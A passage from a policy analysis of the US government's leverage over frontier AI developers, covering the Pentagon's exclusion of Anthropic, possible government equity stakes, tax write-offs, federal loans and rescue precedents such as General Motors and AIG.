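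Anthropic feared the indirect losses much more. An executive told the court that the full set of measures would cut the company's revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could bring in each year, and at least 14% of the February run rate. By that estimate, the Pentagon threatened a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than the share of a state's budget at stake in the Medicaid expansion. The government did not rebut the estimate, but it came from a company that was suing, and it was based on every measure surviving in court.

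Some of the harm appeared before the March injunction. Defence contractors began reviewing whether they could keep using Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with the company.

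Still, Anthropic's run rate more than quadrupled between February and the end of July. Government lawyers cited news of this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company since March 26. She was right about the broad measures, which were in effect for only four weeks. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in force all that time, so the figures suggest that a fast-growing developer can survive exclusion from Pentagon work. They don't show how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the designation.

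Hegseth's original announcement could have done far more damage. Read literally, it covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, part-owns Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic might replace a lost customer within days, but it could not quickly replace the data centres that run its models.

The government's leverage here came mostly from its hold over other companies. A contractor that gets most of its revenue from the Pentagon will give up an AI supplier rather than the Pentagon, so the government can use its contractors to pressure a developer that barely depends on it. This works only as far as those customers matter to the developer. The designation still in force covers contractors' work for the Pentagon but not their other business. The government as a whole may still buy from Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic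 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The effect may be wider than the designation's formal scope, because a company that can't easily separate its military work from the rest may drop Claude altogether. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology.

### The terms that rivals accepted

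OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon also spoke of a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. His memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI signed, because he was a rival who had just lost the business. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was negotiating and trying to make Anthropic feel replaceable.

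The speed of the deal also makes it poor evidence of deterrence. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated a contract in the few hours after seeing Anthropic punished, though it may have known about the ultimatum. Competition for the Pentagon's business probably explains the deal better, because a customer with several willing suppliers can get its terms from one of them without frightening any.

### Did the government win?

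Michael thinks it can. After the September ruling he wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing no private company could put its opinions into the chain of command. The Pentagon kept its "any lawful use" policy and found another supplier, and an appeals court approved the Pentagon's power to exclude a company over the limits that company builds into a product. Other developers now know that if they refuse a term, they could lose their military customers as well as a contract. Exclusion would hurt a smaller developer with mostly government customers much more than it hurt Anthropic.

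There is also a good case that the government failed. It wanted Claude without the two restrictions, and Anthropic has kept them. A judge stopped the broadest measures after four weeks. The government also still depended on Anthropic's technology after declaring the company an unacceptable risk. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. News outlets reported at about the same time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

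The better reading depends on what the government wanted. If it wanted military systems limited only by the law and by commanders, it largely succeeded, but it could have done so by ending the contract and accepting Amodei's offer of help with the move. If it wanted to change Anthropic's policy, it failed. It is harder to tell whether the government deterred other developers, because a developer that quietly drops a safeguard before negotiations leaves no public record.

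Neither outcome gave the government control over what a developer trains and releases. The Pentagon asked only for fewer limits on its own use and could not get even that from a company for which it was a minor customer. A government that wanted stricter limits on the models a developer sells to everyone would be asking for much more. If the full appeals court strikes down the remaining designation, the Pentagon will be left mainly with the power to stop buying. Its purchases under the 2025 agreement were worth at most 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue by July.

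## Could the government buy control by taking shares?

A shareholder with enough votes can elect the directors, who can dismiss a chief executive or stop a release. If every share carries one vote, control costs a little more than half the company's market value, plus any premium the last sellers demand. That sum is now enormous for the leading AI developers, and at most of them it would not buy control.

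### What a stake would cost

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it hoped to raise at least $30 billion more at $1.4 trillion, but concern about the cost of AI infrastructure had made investors cautious. In early November it accepted a smaller round at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19 at $83 each, valuing its existing shares at about $1.1 trillion. By December 3 the price had reached $122.18, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts the company's market value that day at roughly $1.63 trillion.

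| Developer and date | Value, in billions of dollars | Cost of 5% | Cost of half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 43 | 426 |
| OpenAI, sought in September | 1,400 | 70 | 700 |
| OpenAI, November | 1,250 | 63 | 625 |
| Anthropic, offer price in November | 1,100 | 55 | 550 |
| Anthropic, December 3 | 1,630 | 82 | 815 |

The Anthropic figures leave out shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Including those shares, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Scaling that value up proportionally gives about $2.2 trillion for December 3.

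At the latest values, 5% of each company would cost about $144 billion in total. That is three times the Pentagon's unfunded request for AI infrastructure, and more than a year of the Apollo programme would cost at its peak share of GDP. Half of each would cost $1,440 billion, almost exactly the Pentagon's total request for fiscal 2027. The second Trump administration has been unusually keen to buy shares, with 43 deals by the count in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, but together they come to around $30 billion, less than half the price of 5% of OpenAI.

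The share price also changes much faster than Congress can appropriate money. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on November 25 and then rose 65% in eight days, raising the cost of a 5% stake from about $49 billion to $82 billion. An appropriation could be far too small a month after it was written.

A developer may accept conditions from a government that buys newly issued shares, because the developer receives the money. If the government buys on the stock market instead, the money goes to earlier investors, and the government's only leverage is its votes. Anthropic has little need to sell new shares on a government's terms. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering and a private sale to six chip and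 software companies raised another $107.3 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and other purchases, but only $69.8 billion of that is due within a year.

OpenAI is more exposed. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. That revenue is a pace of $40 billion a year, well short of the $70 billion that Axios reported in September. The $15 billion raised so far in the new round would cover about four months of such losses. A government that offered OpenAI new capital in a bad year might therefore get it to accept some terms. But in November the company could still choose among fund managers, venture capital firms and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates.

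### Shares without control

Anthropic's founders arranged its shares so that nobody can buy control on the stock market. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock created by the company's filing. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote as a class. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which pays nothing and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the only Class T share, which also pays nothing and elects four of the seven directors. A government that bought every Class A share could therefore still lose almost any shareholder vote if the founders opposed it.

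Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but they hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

The founders' control can lapse. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days. A government with a large block of Class A shares might then help choose the three directors that the trust does not elect. This would take years, because the board will by then have divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

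The trust would still choose the majority of the board, but its power is limited. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can elect and remove its directors but cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

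Other developers separate money from votes in simpler ways. According to the companies' filings, in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of Alphabet's votes with a little more than a tenth of its shares, because their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its shares. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares without that right.

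Microsoft had shown two years earlier that an investor without votes can still have influence. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Altman was back within five days. Microsoft's leverage came more from offering the staff jobs and supplying computing power than from its rights as an investor. The government could not easily do the same because it lacks the computing power and salaries to offer OpenAI's staff an equal alternative.

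### The state as a passive owner

When the government bought shares in Intel in August 2025, it accepted limits on its control. It invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker but received no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal included a five-year right to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This right discourages Intel from taking that step, which Washington fears, and is the part of the deal that comes closest to control.

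The government gave up some of its hold over Intel in the deal, because it exchanged conditional grants for shares without conditions. Most of the $8.9 billion was money Congress had provided for chip manufacturing and officials had already awarded to Intel, to be paid as the company met construction milestones. The rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had also received $2.2 billion on terms that let the government recover the money or share in profits, and the deal cancelled those terms.

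Mint reports that the value of the government's Intel stake rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, still more than four times what the government paid. Trump had demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, two weeks before the deal, and Tan kept his job. This suggests that Trump's public attack helped the government get the shares, but there is much less sign that the shares have since changed what Intel does.

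### A veto for nothing

When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025, the government paid nothing and came away with far stronger rights than it has at Intel. The law lets the president block foreign takeovers on national security grounds, and Joe Biden had blocked this one in January. Trump allowed it in exchange for a golden share, a single share with special rights. Under the company's charter, U.S. Steel needs Trump's consent, or that of someone he names, to do any of the following:

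- cut or delay about $11 billion of promised investment;
- change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- transfer production or jobs abroad;
- close or idle plants before agreed dates;
- buy a competing American business.

The president also appoints one of the independent directors. When Trump leaves office, his rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

Within three months, the government had threatened to use this veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there but keep paying the roughly 800 people affected. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use his rights to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. This is the clearest case so far of the American government using a share, which it got for free,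 to change a company's decision.

The government had leverage over Nippon Steel because the company needed its permission to buy U.S. Steel. In return for that one approval, the government got a golden share with lasting veto rights. The same approach could work on an AI developer that needed something equally important from the government, if officials asked in return for a veto over releasing models or moving them abroad. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies with mostly American owners, so the president can't use the law on foreign takeovers to get this leverage over them. A veto over releases would also be harder to use than one over plant closures, because officials would have to know what an unreleased model can do before deciding whether to block it, while a plant closure is easy to see.

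Two American states have obtained some influence over OpenAI without owning shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the company's 2025 reorganisation in court because it involved a charity's assets. They let it go ahead after OpenAI promised that the OpenAI Foundation would keep its power over the board and that a safety committee under the Foundation could halt a release. Delaware also secured advance notice of major changes in governance. These commitments cover release decisions directly, which the federal government's stake in Intel would not do even if Intel made AI models. However, they depend on how closely the two state offices watch the company.

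### One per cent in China

China's government takes tiny stakes, which it calls "special management shares", in subsidiaries of the country's technology companies. In 2021 an investor backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and other state bodies paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds important licences for the company's Chinese apps. The social network Weibo sold 1% of a subsidiary for about 10.7 million yuan, and a similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. The state's investor appoints one of the ByteDance subsidiary's three directors and chose an official from the internet regulator. According to the Financial Times, the subsidiary's charter gives that director a say in strategy, senior appointments and content policing.

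There is little public evidence that these directors have overruled anyone. ByteDance has told American lawmakers that the holding exists to satisfy Chinese licensing rules and does not affect its business abroad. ByteDance has a strong interest in seeming independent of Beijing, and board minutes that might contradict its account are not public.

Chinese regulators also exerted control without owning shares. In 2018, three years before the state took a special share in a ByteDance subsidiary, they closed a popular ByteDance joke app, and the company's founder apologised publicly. In 2020 they stopped the $37 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. A director on the board may tell officials about plans earlier, and may lead managers to censor themselves, but the state's power to close a product matters more. An American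 government with the same 1% stake but without that power would have one director, whom the rest of the board could outvote.

### Money from the Gulf

Persian Gulf governments have invested without asking for much control. MGX, an investment company set up by Abu Dhabi in 2024, has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Nairametrics reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, became a significant minority shareholder, and expected its holding to convert into SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged. SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and $3 billion is about 0.2% of that.

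In a 2025 staff memo published by Wired, Amodei wrote that Gulf investors might gain "soft power" over Anthropic because it would hope for their money in later rounds. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and to refuse any conditions it disliked. He was describing dependence in Emerson's sense, and Anthropic's November offering probably reduced that dependence a great deal.

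Gulf governments seem to want financial returns, access to chips, and data centres at home, and they can seek the last two through separate agreements with developers and with Washington. There is little sign that any of them tried to buy control over releases, so their investments are poor evidence that a government can do so.

### The proposals of 2026

Trump said in early June that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His stated purpose was to share the gains in a "partnership with the American public". Later that month he was still saying that a stake would make Americans rich, Hale reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026).

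OpenAI proposed donating shares to the government through a "Public Wealth Fund", and by July it had discussed a figure of 5%. Altman suggested that each leading developer put 5% into a public fund. At November's valuation, OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $63 billion and cost the Treasury nothing. The shares would give the public money but no say over model releases, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

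Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public stake of 50%, but that alone would not give the government control of Anthropic or OpenAI. The founders' single share in Anthropic would still outvote half of its ordinary shares, and the OpenAI Foundation would keep its right to choose directors. The government would need a law overriding both arrangements. A Congress willing to pass that law could instead pass rules on releases without taking shares, so the proposal makes more sense as a way to divide AI profits than as a way to govern AI.

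A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In October, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. The 5% matches the share that OpenAI discussed, but Anthropic wholly owns the fund. The 846.8 million non-voting shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The public may receive some of the money but has no enforceable claim to it.

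Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME in the autumn. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" and pointed to Intel as a success. He flatly rejected nationalising the laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. The article also mentions an expected government stake in Nvidia.

A stake in Nvidia could matter more than one in a developer. Nvidia has one class of voting shares, and Jensen Huang owns only a few percent of them, so a large shareholder would have influence. Every leading developer except Google depends heavily on Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI also depends on Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus. With enough votes, the government could in principle affect which developers get chips and credit. But Nvidia's size would make those votes expensive, and under the same terms as the Intel deal, the government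 would promise to cast most of them as Nvidia's board wished.

### Objections

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has objected to government stakes in developers, even though he spent months trying to change Anthropic's terms. He evidently did not see ownership as the way to do it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that regulates companies it partly owns to a referee who owns part of a team.

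The legal objection to taking shares is that Congress has not authorised it. Mint describes many of the administration's deals as bespoke structures whose legal authority, according to analysts, is untested. The Intel deal used money that Congress had already provided for chips, but there is no comparable fund for AI developers. Federal law also requires an agency to have specific authority before it can acquire a company to act on its behalf. Donated shares would avoid the purchase price, but money that officials receive for the government must normally go to the Treasury's general fund, so a fund that paid dividends to citizens would need its own law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so that law would need support from both parties.

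### Would an owner still regulate?

Cato's worry is plausible, and research on public ownership gives it some support. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned facilities under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones were more likely to break the rules and less likely to be penalized. Regulators seem to find it harder to punish another part of government. This evidence only partly applies to OpenAI, because governments owned those power plants, hospitals and water systems outright, while a 5% stake would leave the rest of the company to private shareholders. The owners were also mostly local governments, overseen by federal or state regulators.

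Export policy is a closer but more ambiguous comparison. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on national security grounds. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump allowed sales of a stronger chip in return for 25%. Looser rules and payments arrived together, as critics of public stakes would predict. However, the first concession came before the payment, and Nvidia had been lobbying for it for months, so the money may have served to justify a decision Trump had already made.

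Owning shares would give the government only a small direct financial reason to avoid safety rules. Stakes of 5% in both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $144 billion, or roughly $420 per American. If a safety rule cut the value of both companies by a fifth, the one-time loss would be about $85 a person. Many Americans already own more than $420 of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon stock through their retirement funds, so a government that fears a fall in share prices already has reason to hesitate over such rules. Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, when the government owned no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

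Politics could make the government more tempted to protect the companies than the sums involved suggest. Voters who received a yearly AI dividend might defend it fiercely, and a president who boasts about the Intel stake would not want the government's AI shares to lose value. Developers may be counting on this. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profits. If he is right about OpenAI, offering the government shares resembles offering it a board seat, which Pfeffer and Salancik counted among the ways a company can reduce its dependence, and OpenAI might gain more influence from the deal than the government would.

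Owning shares could also create a conflict of interest, depending on which department held them. The Commerce Department holds the Intel stake and also writes export rules for Intel's competitors, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. If the department also owned part of OpenAI, it would be assessing the safety of a product whose sales it profited from. A separate fund that held non-voting shares and took no part in regulation would reduce this conflict, but it would give up any control the shares might have carried.

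## Do tax relief, loans and rescues give the government a hold on developers?

Washington's largest support for AI construction probably comes through tax breaks, which appropriations totals leave out. A company that buys a server can deduct the cost from its taxable profit, but normally has to spread the deduction over several years. The tax and spending law of July 2025 permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. A 2017 law had also allowed this, but the share that companies could deduct immediately was falling by 20 percentage points a year and would have reached zero in 2027.

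### What the write-off is worth

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of servers and pays federal corporate tax at 21%. The ordinary five-year depreciation schedule spreads the deductions over six tax years, because the rules treat the equipment as arriving halfway through the first.

| Tax year | Deduction on the ordinary schedule, in billions of dollars | Tax saved on the schedule | Tax saved with the full write-off |
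| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 4.2 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Value today at a 5% discount rate | | 19.3 | 21.0 |

The write-off lowers the company's tax in the first year by $16.8 billion. The company pays that money back over the next five years, when it has no deductions left, so its total saving is $21 billion either way. It gains only the use of the money in the meantime, which is worth about $1.7 billion at a 5% discount rate and about $3.1 billion at 10%.

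A company that keeps building can keep postponing the repayment. If it bought $100 billion of servers every year, after five years it would have put off about $38 billion of tax, and each new write-off would replace one that was running out. In effect, the government would be lending it that amount interest-free for as long as it kept buying.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2025 that the full write-off would cost about $363 billion over ten years across all industries. If half of the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend this year buys qualifying equipment for American sites, the write-off lowers their first-year tax on that equipment by roughly $61 billion. The lasting gain, at a 5% discount rate, is about $6 billion. In cash terms, the companies therefore receive more from the write-off this year than the $46 billion the Pentagon wanted for its own AI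 infrastructure, and no committee has to approve the write-off again. Meta told investors in October 2025 that it expected the new law to cut its federal tax payments significantly in that year and later ones.

Little of this reaches developers directly. The deduction goes to whoever owns the servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. The owner may pass on some of the saving through lower rent. A company that makes losses, as OpenAI does, has no profit to set extra deductions against and must carry them forward until it makes one.

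### Could Congress attach conditions?

Officials cannot withhold the write-off from a single developer, but Congress could make it conditional, as it has done with other tax relief. A chipmaker that claims the investment credit in the 2022 CHIPS Act must repay it if the company substantially expands chip production in China within ten years. The Inflation Reduction Act, passed the same year, made many energy credits five times larger for projects that pay prevailing wages and hire apprentices.

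Such a condition could secure only limited concessions, because a company that refused it would go back to the ordinary schedule and lose about 1.7% of the price of its servers. That loss might persuade a hyperscaler to accept an outside security audit, but hardly to give officials a veto over its models. A condition that touched on what a model may say would also invite a constitutional challenge, since in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made veterans sign a loyalty declaration to get a property tax exemption.

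There seems to be no prominent proposal to tie the write-off to how developers test or release models. The best-known request was for more tax relief. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the CHIPS Act credit, now 35%, to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. On $100 billion of servers, the credit would be worth about $28 billion after accounting for the deductions a company gives up to claim it. That is about sixteen times the value of the write-off, and a Congress that granted it could reasonably expect a lot in return.

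Critics of the industry see general relief of this kind as a way of avoiding such bargains. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or credit guarantees, while a covert one props it up with looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition, in a form that hides who benefits. Their examples of covert bailouts are a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November and a Securities and Exchange Commission decision to exempt some data-centre debt from regulatory requirements. "Bailout" is a doubtful word for help to companies that are mostly solvent, but the distinction matters for leverage because the government negotiates with a particular company in an overt rescue and usually doesn't in a covert one.

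### How far a federal dollar goes in a loan

Officials approve loans one borrower at a time, so they can ask each borrower for something in return. A loan also costs the budget much less than its face value. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress appropriates only the credit subsidy, which is the loan's expected lifetime cost to the government in present value. If an agency lends $100 million and expects repayments worth $90 million today, the subsidy is $10 million. The Treasury supplies the other $90 million without a further appropriation.

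The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital makes such loans. The 2025 law authorised up to $200 billion of lending, and the Pentagon asked for $20 billion in credit subsidy to use that authority, or ten cents for each dollar lent. That request is part of the stalled reconciliation package. The lending limit is close to the $218 billion of bonds that the five biggest spenders sold in the first nine months of 2026. At the same subsidy rate, the $46 billion AI infrastructure request would support $460 billion of loans, almost as much as the lowest cost estimate for OpenAI's whole Ohio campus. These figures are the strongest objection to the third step of the erosion argument, that no plausible appropriation could close the gap.

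The ten-cent rate would not last long in AI, however, because the subsidy rises with the risk. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, has about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Reuters report that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached 13.14% a year, and that some of its bonds yielded nearly 18%. If lenders would recover 40% after a default, that insurance price implies losses of about 37% on a five-year loan. At that rate, $20 billion of subsidy would support only about $54 billion of lending. The government would estimate smaller losses, because market prices include a reward for bearing risk that federal credit accounting leaves out. Still, the companies most willing to accept conditions for a federal loan would use up the subsidy fastest, while Microsoft, which would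 use almost none, has no reason to apply.

Federal loans and guarantees have so far supported AI mainly by financing electricity projects. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. A month earlier it guaranteed $1.6 billion of debt for transmission lines owned by American Electric Power, which expects heavy demand from data centres. No federal agency appears to have lent to a frontier developer or financed a large private AI data centre. The Office of Strategic Capital could perhaps do so, because its remit includes "critical technologies", but its budget request mentions neither developers nor data centres.

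### What a lender can demand

Loan contracts contain covenants, promises that the borrower must keep until it has repaid. Some are financial, such as a limit on further debt, and others govern conduct, such as a requirement to report regularly or a ban on selling important assets. A lender can also make a change of ownership a default. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can demand full repayment immediately. A federal lender to a developer could in principle require outside testing before a release, security standards for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or notice of large training runs.

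The Department of Energy's $465 million loan to Tesla in 2010 even restricted share sales by Elon Musk. Until a year after Tesla finished the Model S project, it would be in default if Musk and his affiliates kept less than 65% of the shares they held when Tesla signed. The government also held rights to buy Tesla shares, which it could use only if the loan lasted long enough. In May 2013, as its share price soared, Tesla raised about $1 billion from investors and repaid the loan nine years early. Repayment ended both the covenants and the share rights. A developer that borrowed from the government in a bad year could likewise repay in a good one, so a lender that wants lasting influence needs something that survives repayment, like the golden share in U.S. Steel.

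A weak borrower can cause the opposite problem. Solyndra, a solar panel maker, received a federal guarantee for $535 million of loans. When it ran short of cash in early 2011, the Department of Energy could have let it default. Instead, the department agreed that private investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid that money before taxpayers. Solyndra went bankrupt later that year. The department had the contractual rights it needed but made concessions because using those rights would have meant admitting the loss.

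### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

The American government gained its strongest financial hold over large private companies during the financial crisis. The insurer AIG had guaranteed mortgage securities that were collapsing, and in September 2008 it ran out of cash a day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs tried to arrange a private loan but failed. The Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took rights to 79.9% of the company. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, replaced its chief executive.

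The government did not always get its way with AIG, even though it owned four-fifths of the company. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to the unit behind much of its losses, saying its contracts required them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also asked the banks that held AIG's guarantees to accept less than they were owed. Most refused, and the New York Fed arranged for the banks to receive full value on about $62 billion of securities.

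General Motors is a better example of what a lender can do. In December 2008 the Bush administration lent the company $13.4 billion. The terms capped executive pay, stopped dividends, let officials inspect the books and block large transactions, and required a plan for making the company viable. In March 2009 the Obama administration judged that plan inadequate and told the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to leave, which he did. The government owned no voting shares in General Motors then, but it could remove him because the company would have run out of money within weeks without another loan.

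In June the Treasury lent about $30 billion more to carry General Motors through bankruptcy, and received 61% of the new company and the right to choose most of its directors. It used these powers sparingly, and the administration said it would stay out of daily management. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost more than $10 billion in total. A government in the same position with an AI developer might be just as reluctant to decide which models to release.

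Congress has since made it harder to rescue single companies. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, its emergency lending power. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits that power to programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, forbids lending to insolvent ones and requires the Treasury secretary's approval. The Treasury's authority to make new commitments from the 2008 bailout fund, which paid for the General Motors rescue, ended in 2010. Some tools remain, such as the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve for steadying currency markets, which the Treasury used in 2008 to guarantee money market funds. A rescue of OpenAI on the scale of General Motors would almost certainly need a new law.

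### OpenAI and the federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and the government to help finance its data centres. She said the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*) and that federal guarantees could "really drop the cost of the financing" (Stocktwits, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025). With a federal guarantee, lenders would rely on the Treasury's credit rather than OpenAI's, and each percentage point off the interest on $100 billion of debt saves $1 billion a year.

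After a hostile reaction, she wrote on LinkedIn within a day or so that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman denied having or wanting government guarantees. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025) reports his reasoning that the country had at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place." Officials told reporters the next day that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

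Few people in the dispute discussed what the government might have received for a guarantee. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, came closest when he asked what the public should expect in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until officials had no choice but to pay.

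Nine months later OpenAI got its backstop from Nvidia, through the guarantee of up to $105 billion for its Ohio leases. The erosion argument fits this episode well. The government could have provided a backstop with conditions attached but declined, and a private company with its own reasons to help provided one instead. Nvidia has probably gained more influence over OpenAI's construction plans than the Treasury has.

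Politicians have since taken a firmer stand against rescues. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a nonbinding resolution with 11 other House Democrats. The draft (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI firms, or for financial firms exposed to them. It favors ordinary bankruptcy, with help for workers and pension holders. Senator Adam Schiff planned a Senate resolution, and Bernie Sanders told the companies that they would not be bailed out, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

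The administration denies that AI companies need rescuing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down the risk to the financial system in October, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said in November that AI companies were "really printing money" and that profits at OpenAI and Anthropic were "through the roof". Mint's *AI boom replicating a dot-com bubble?* compares his claim with the companies' accounts. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, but it made an operating loss of nearly $1.3 billion. In the third quarter, CoreWeave lost $709 million, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was larger than its revenue.

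### Would a crash strengthen the government's hand?

In a downturn, the government might become the only lender left to companies such as Oracle, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which need outside money to keep building or paying rent. According to Emerson, their dependence would give the government leverage that it lacks while capital is plentiful.

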